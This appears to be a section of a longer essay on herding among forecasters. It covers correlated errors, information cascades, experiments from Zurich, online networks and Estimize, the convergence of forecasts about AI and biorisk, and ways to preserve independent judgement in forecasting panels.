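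## Herding among forecasters who see one another's answers

Forecasters can anchor on other people's answers too. Unlike the number on a rigged wheel, those answers may contain real information, so when a panel's forecasts move closer together, it matters whether its members were anchoring or learning from one another.

The forecasters may have learned something from one another. If one shows that a benchmark's answer key is full of mistakes, the others should change their estimates, and the group will probably become more accurate.

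The forecasters may also have copied one another to save effort or protect their reputation. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) recounts Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which people gave an obviously false answer to a factual question after seeing that everyone else disagreed with them. When Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated the experiment in 1955, people conformed less if they answered anonymously.

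Forecasters can even agree without any contact, for example because they all relied on the same outdated leaderboard.

Herding is the loss of independent information when forecasters move towards one another's answers. Copying causes it, so hiding the answers can prevent it. Hiding them does not prevent the similar errors that come from having read the same material beforehand.

### What correlated errors cost

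Suppose each forecaster's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation $r$. The variance of the mean of $n$ forecasts combines $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $r\sigma^2$, divided by $n^2$:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

The mean of $m$ independent forecasts has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal shows how many independent forecasters the group is worth:

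$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Forecasters | $r = 0.01$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 75 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| 3,000 | 97 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

If the correlation $r$ between forecasters' errors is 0.1, a group of 300 is about as accurate as 10 independent forecasters, and if $r$ is 0.3, about as accurate as 3. Adding more people can never raise this equivalent number above $1/r$.

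Recruiting forecasters from a different community can therefore help more than recruiting more from the same one. If $r$ is 0.3, a panel of 150 is equivalent to about 3.3 independent forecasters, and doubling it to 300 hardly changes that. If the second 150 instead come from a community whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, the panel is equivalent to about 6.6.

The formula assumes the same correlation between every pair of forecasters, and it leaves out any bias that the whole group shares. An analyst can't work out $r$ from how closely the answers agree, because forecasters who are all nearly right will agree too. Estimating $r$ takes many questions with known answers, and there are none about AI catastrophe.

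### How an information cascade starts

In an information cascade, people ignore their own evidence because of what others have already said. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a model of this in 1992. In a simple version, forecasters take turns saying whether an AI system will pass a test. "Yes" and "no" seem equally likely at the start, and each forecaster has some private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time.

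1. Ann's evidence points to "yes", so she says "yes".
2. Bob's evidence also points to "yes", so he agrees. (If it had pointed to "no", it would have cancelled out Ann's, and we can assume he would have followed his own.)
3. Carol's evidence points to "no". But she can infer two pieces of evidence for "yes" and has only one against, so she says "yes".
4. Dan realises that Carol would have said "yes" whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as she was and also says "yes", as does everyone after him.

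The first two people both have correct evidence 49% of the time and both have misleading evidence 9% of the time. Otherwise their evidence cancels out and the next two people are in the same position. The group therefore settles on the right answer with probability $0.49/(0.49+0.09)$, or 84%, even if thousands of people follow. Five people who answered separately and took a majority vote would also be right 84% of the time, and 300 would almost never be wrong.

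In this example, Carol gives herself the best chance of being right, but the group never learns what she knew, even though nobody is lazy or vain.

Stating probabilities helps, because forecasters can learn more from an exact number than from a "yes". If Bob says 84%, Carol can work out that his evidence agreed with Ann's. But she can also make a different mistake, which is to count Ann's evidence twice. Suppose Carol's own evidence also points to "yes", so the correct probability is 93%. If she treats Ann's 70% and Bob's 84% as separate opinions, she arrives at 97%, because Bob's forecast already includes Ann's evidence. This mistake is easy to make on a forecasting site, where people seldom know how much of another person's forecast came from the aggregate.

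### Guesses, networks and company earnings

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on herding. In groups of 12, 144 students in Zurich answered six questions about geography and crime, five times each. Between attempts they saw the group's mean answer, all 12 answers, or neither, depending on the question. They were paid only for getting close to the truth, not for agreeing with one another.

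Seeing one another's answers greatly narrowed the range of the students' estimates but did not significantly reduce the group's error. As the range narrowed, the true value tended to end up towards its edge instead of near the middle, and the students became more confident. A government that consulted such a group afterwards would find confident people in close agreement, even though their combined estimate had not clearly improved.

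The individual students did get better. By the Diversity Prediction Theorem, if the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall too. Becker cites a reanalysis of the data that confirmed the improvement.

The choice of average also complicates the result. Lorenz and colleagues showed students the arithmetic mean of the guesses but judged the groups by the geometric mean. When students guessed the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, the arithmetic mean of their first guesses was 838, because a few were enormous, and the geometric mean was 174. The true number was 198. Most guesses were too low, so seeing the inflated mean pulled them up towards the truth, which probably explains why the group's error fell slightly when students were shown the arithmetic mean.

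*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a more encouraging result from 1,360 people recruited online. Participants estimated things like the calories in a plate of food, then revised their answers twice. Some were in networks of 40 and saw the average answer of the people they were connected to. In decentralised networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in centralised ones a randomly chosen person had far more than the rest. A control group revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

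In the decentralised networks, the spread of answers fell by 43%, roughly what the Zurich experiment would suggest. But the error of the mean fell by 10% and that of the median by 12%, while neither changed significantly in the control group. The likely reason is that people whose first answers were more accurate changed them less, and so had more influence.

In the centralised networks, the group's accuracy depended on the person in the middle. The error of the mean fell by 43% when that person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away from it. Overall, accuracy did not reliably improve.

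The experiment closest to real forecasting comes from Estimize, a website where users predict companies' earnings. For *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) worked with the site in 2015 to hide other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users. They paired each resulting "blind" forecast with one made within 24 hours of it by another user who could see others' forecasts. Both groups could see the forecast of Wall Street analysts.

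The blind forecasts were individually less accurate, but their mean was closer to the truth for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. Da and Huang report a $p$-value below 0.0001 for this. That seems too low, since a fair coin would land heads at least 62 times in 103 tosses about 2.4% of the time. By that measure, the evidence is only moderately strong.

In a pilot covering 13 companies, users made blind forecasts and could then revise them after seeing the others'. The mean of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the mean of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one, but the differences were small. For Facebook, the blind mean was off by 2.27 cents a share and the revised mean by 2.36 cents.

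Estimize switched to blind forecasting for everyone in November 2015. Its consensus beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% of the time in the year after the switch. Other things may have changed over those years, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

### Why the results differ

In all three experiments, individuals' estimates became more accurate and more similar. The group's mean estimate improves only if average individual error falls more than the variance of the estimates does, which may or may not happen.

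Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Becker argues that the Zurich study was too small to detect an improvement of the size seen in the larger experiment.

In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) calls centralisation the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. On Estimize, some users attracted far more attention than others, and later forecasts tended to follow theirs, although these users were no more accurate than anyone else. Users also arrived one after another, so errors in early forecasts often survived in the final consensus. In the network experiment, everyone answered independently before seeing any other answers. But users in the Estimize pilot did too, and seeing other forecasts still made their mean worse, so the order of answering can't be the whole explanation.

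Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the Zurich and network studies. They conclude that the effect of centralisation, where some people have more influence than others, depends on the group's first answers. Centralisation helped when a few answers were far higher than the rest, but groups did better with equal influence when the answers were spread fairly symmetrically.

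The five forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 40% show why this can happen. Their mean is 10.2%, and we can assume the right answer is 1%. If one forecaster, chosen at random, gets an extra third of the total weight and all five share the other two thirds equally, the result is closer to 1% in four cases out of five, because the chosen person is usually not the one who said 40%. In the fifth case it is about 20%, so the average error is the same as before. Almaatouq and colleagues measured how often a centralised group would be closer to the truth, but a regulator might care more about how large the errors are.

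An analyst can also deal with extreme answers by taking the median, which is 1% here, without forecasters influencing one another. Skewed first answers alone are therefore a weak reason to let forecasters on catastrophe questions see one another's numbers.

Private information may also matter. Some Estimize users may be employees or customers of the company whose results they forecast and know things that analysts don't, whereas nobody has inside knowledge of a photograph of sweets in a jar. Forecasters of AI progress seem more like the Estimize users because some of them build or test the systems, so copying would lose more information. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

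### What each method reveals, and when

Metaculus hides its community prediction only at first, so someone who joins later can see the aggregate before answering. Estimize adopted a rule in 2015 that users can't see others' forecasts until they have made their own, however late they arrive.

The difference can be large on a question that attracts people over many months. Suppose the first five forecasters average 10%, and each of the next 95 would say 2% if they answered alone. The mean of all 100 would be 2.4%. If each newcomer instead answers halfway between 2% and the current mean, the final mean is 3.8%. (Metaculus's weighted median would give different numbers.)

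Traders in a market can always see the price, but a trader who agrees with it has no reason to trade, so copying doesn't give the first opinion extra votes as it does in a poll. Herding can still happen if a trader buys only because the price has risen and others mistake the purchase for new information. Traders can also learn a lot from a price if they know what kind of evidence the others have, as in Osipov and Osipov's example with three possible outcomes.

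A Delphi panel collects private answers before giving any feedback, so the organiser can always go back to them. Almaatouq and colleagues regard the Delphi method as more decentralised than open discussion, in which talkative or persuasive people gain influence. But even without discussion, the Zurich students came to agree more and feel surer without becoming collectively more accurate, so the spread of a panel's final answers probably understates its uncertainty.

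In a swarm, everyone sees the marker from the start, so there are no independent answers to go back to unless the organiser collects them beforehand. Stubborn people have extra influence, which would help if they were better informed. In the network experiment, the people who changed their answers least were better informed, but nobody knows whether that holds for AI risk.

### Why biorisk forecasts converged

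The clearest case of forecasts about AI moving together is the second survey about the Active Site laboratory trial. In the first survey, a quarter of the estimates of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, so the middle half covered a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues report a much narrower range in the second survey, after the forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

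The range of forecasts may have narrowed because forecasters learned that language models had helped beginners less than most of them expected, which gave people with high estimates a reason to lower them. Copying could explain the narrowing just as well, since people at either extreme may have moved towards the middle once they saw how unusual their answers were. Twelve of the 77 forecasters also didn't return, and if they held extreme views, their absence could have narrowed the range without anyone changing their mind.

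Nine people raised their estimates, which is an odd response to a disappointing trial. They may have moved towards the others' estimates, or other news about AI in the three months between the surveys may have worried them. The published summary doesn't give the nine people's initial estimates, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

The researchers could have separated these explanations by randomly assigning people to see the trial's results, the other forecasts, both or neither. But 65 people would have made only about 16 per group, so a convincing test would need a larger panel.

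The forecasters agreed even more closely about what would happen if someone repeated the trial in 2026. The middle half of their answers for people with language models ran from 6% to 7.5%. This agreement looks like the effect of a shared source, because everyone had just learned that the 2025 figure was 5.2%. If that figure was low by chance, nearly all of these forecasts will be too low.

Seeing other forecasts doesn't always make people agree, however, as the XPT's lack of convergence on extinction shows.

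### Shared reading and recruitment

There is some evidence that AI forecasters come from overlapping groups, such as LEAP's many experts with ties to effective altruism, AI Digest's newsletter readers and the small community of superforecasters. These forecasters probably share some sources, but it is unclear how much their errors are correlated as a result. Reweighting LEAP's panel hardly changed its main results, so ties to effective altruism probably weren't responsible for them. Most XPT participants underestimated AI's progress on the same four tests, which could be because they relied on the same sources or because the progress was hard to predict from any source.

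Many AI forecasters plausibly start from the same few charts and scenarios, which may make $r$ high enough that a panel of 300 is only as informative as a handful of independent forecasters. This is a conjecture, and any value of $r$ for AI forecasts is currently a guess. Researchers could test the conjecture by asking forecasters what they read before answering, then checking whether people with similar reading lists make more similar errors on benchmark questions.

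### Remedies

Collecting independent answers before forecasters see one another's takes little effort, and the Estimize experiment supports doing so. Individual forecasts may be worse when forecasters can't see others' answers, so the best time to ask depends on how the forecasts will be used. Someone who needs one adviser's opinion should ask after the adviser has seen what others think, while someone who will average many opinions should ask before. An organiser can also collect both answers and, on questions that resolve, check which set gives the better aggregate.

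Even a first answer may not be fully independent if people know that others will see it. In the Zurich experiment, students' first guesses seemed less spread out when they expected the group to receive feedback. Lorenz and colleagues suggest the students may have worried about being too far from the rest, although nobody could see who had said what. It may help to keep the first answers private and share only the answers from a later round.

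Delaying disclosure protects the forecasts made before it from herding. Because errors in early Estimize forecasts tended to persist, it makes sense to wait until a fair number of people have answered. None of the experiments above compared different delays, so there is little basis for choosing between a day and a month.

Showing forecasters one another's arguments without the numbers should let them learn without giving them an estimate to copy. The evidence is indirect. Becker describes a 1973 study by Gustafson and colleagues in which discussion improved estimates and written feedback did not, but the groups were small and had more practice than the people who answered alone. In a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues, small groups that talked were more accurate than large crowds of separate individuals, and giving explicit reasons seemed important. Participants in these discussions could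 presumably also mention their numbers. A Delphi organiser could test the idea directly by sending half the panel only the written reasons and the other half both the reasons and the estimates.

Another approach, proposed in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, is to let people influence one another and then favour those who resist. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* notes that selecting such people has improved accuracy in earlier work. This is consistent with the network experiment, in which accurate people changed their answers less. On a question about extinction, however, the method could reward dogmatism, because nobody can check whether the people who kept their answers were right.

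Pay can also make herding worse, as *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* found. Reciprocal scoring goes further by paying people to predict the group's answer. An alternative is to reward each person for how much their forecast improves the aggregate, so that someone who copies the aggregate earns nothing.

In a poll that takes a simple mean, this reward encourages exaggeration. If four people say 40% and a fifth believes the right answer is 50%, the fifth has to say 90% to bring the mean to 50%. A market that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule avoids this problem, because traders earn money by moving the price to the probability they believe. Estimize uses a cruder system that gives points for beating the Wall Street consensus. Bold forecasts earn large rewards if they prove right and large penalties if they prove wrong. On average, Estimize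 users put too much weight on their own information, and Da and Huang point out that such overconfidence can make the consensus more accurate by offsetting some of the herding.
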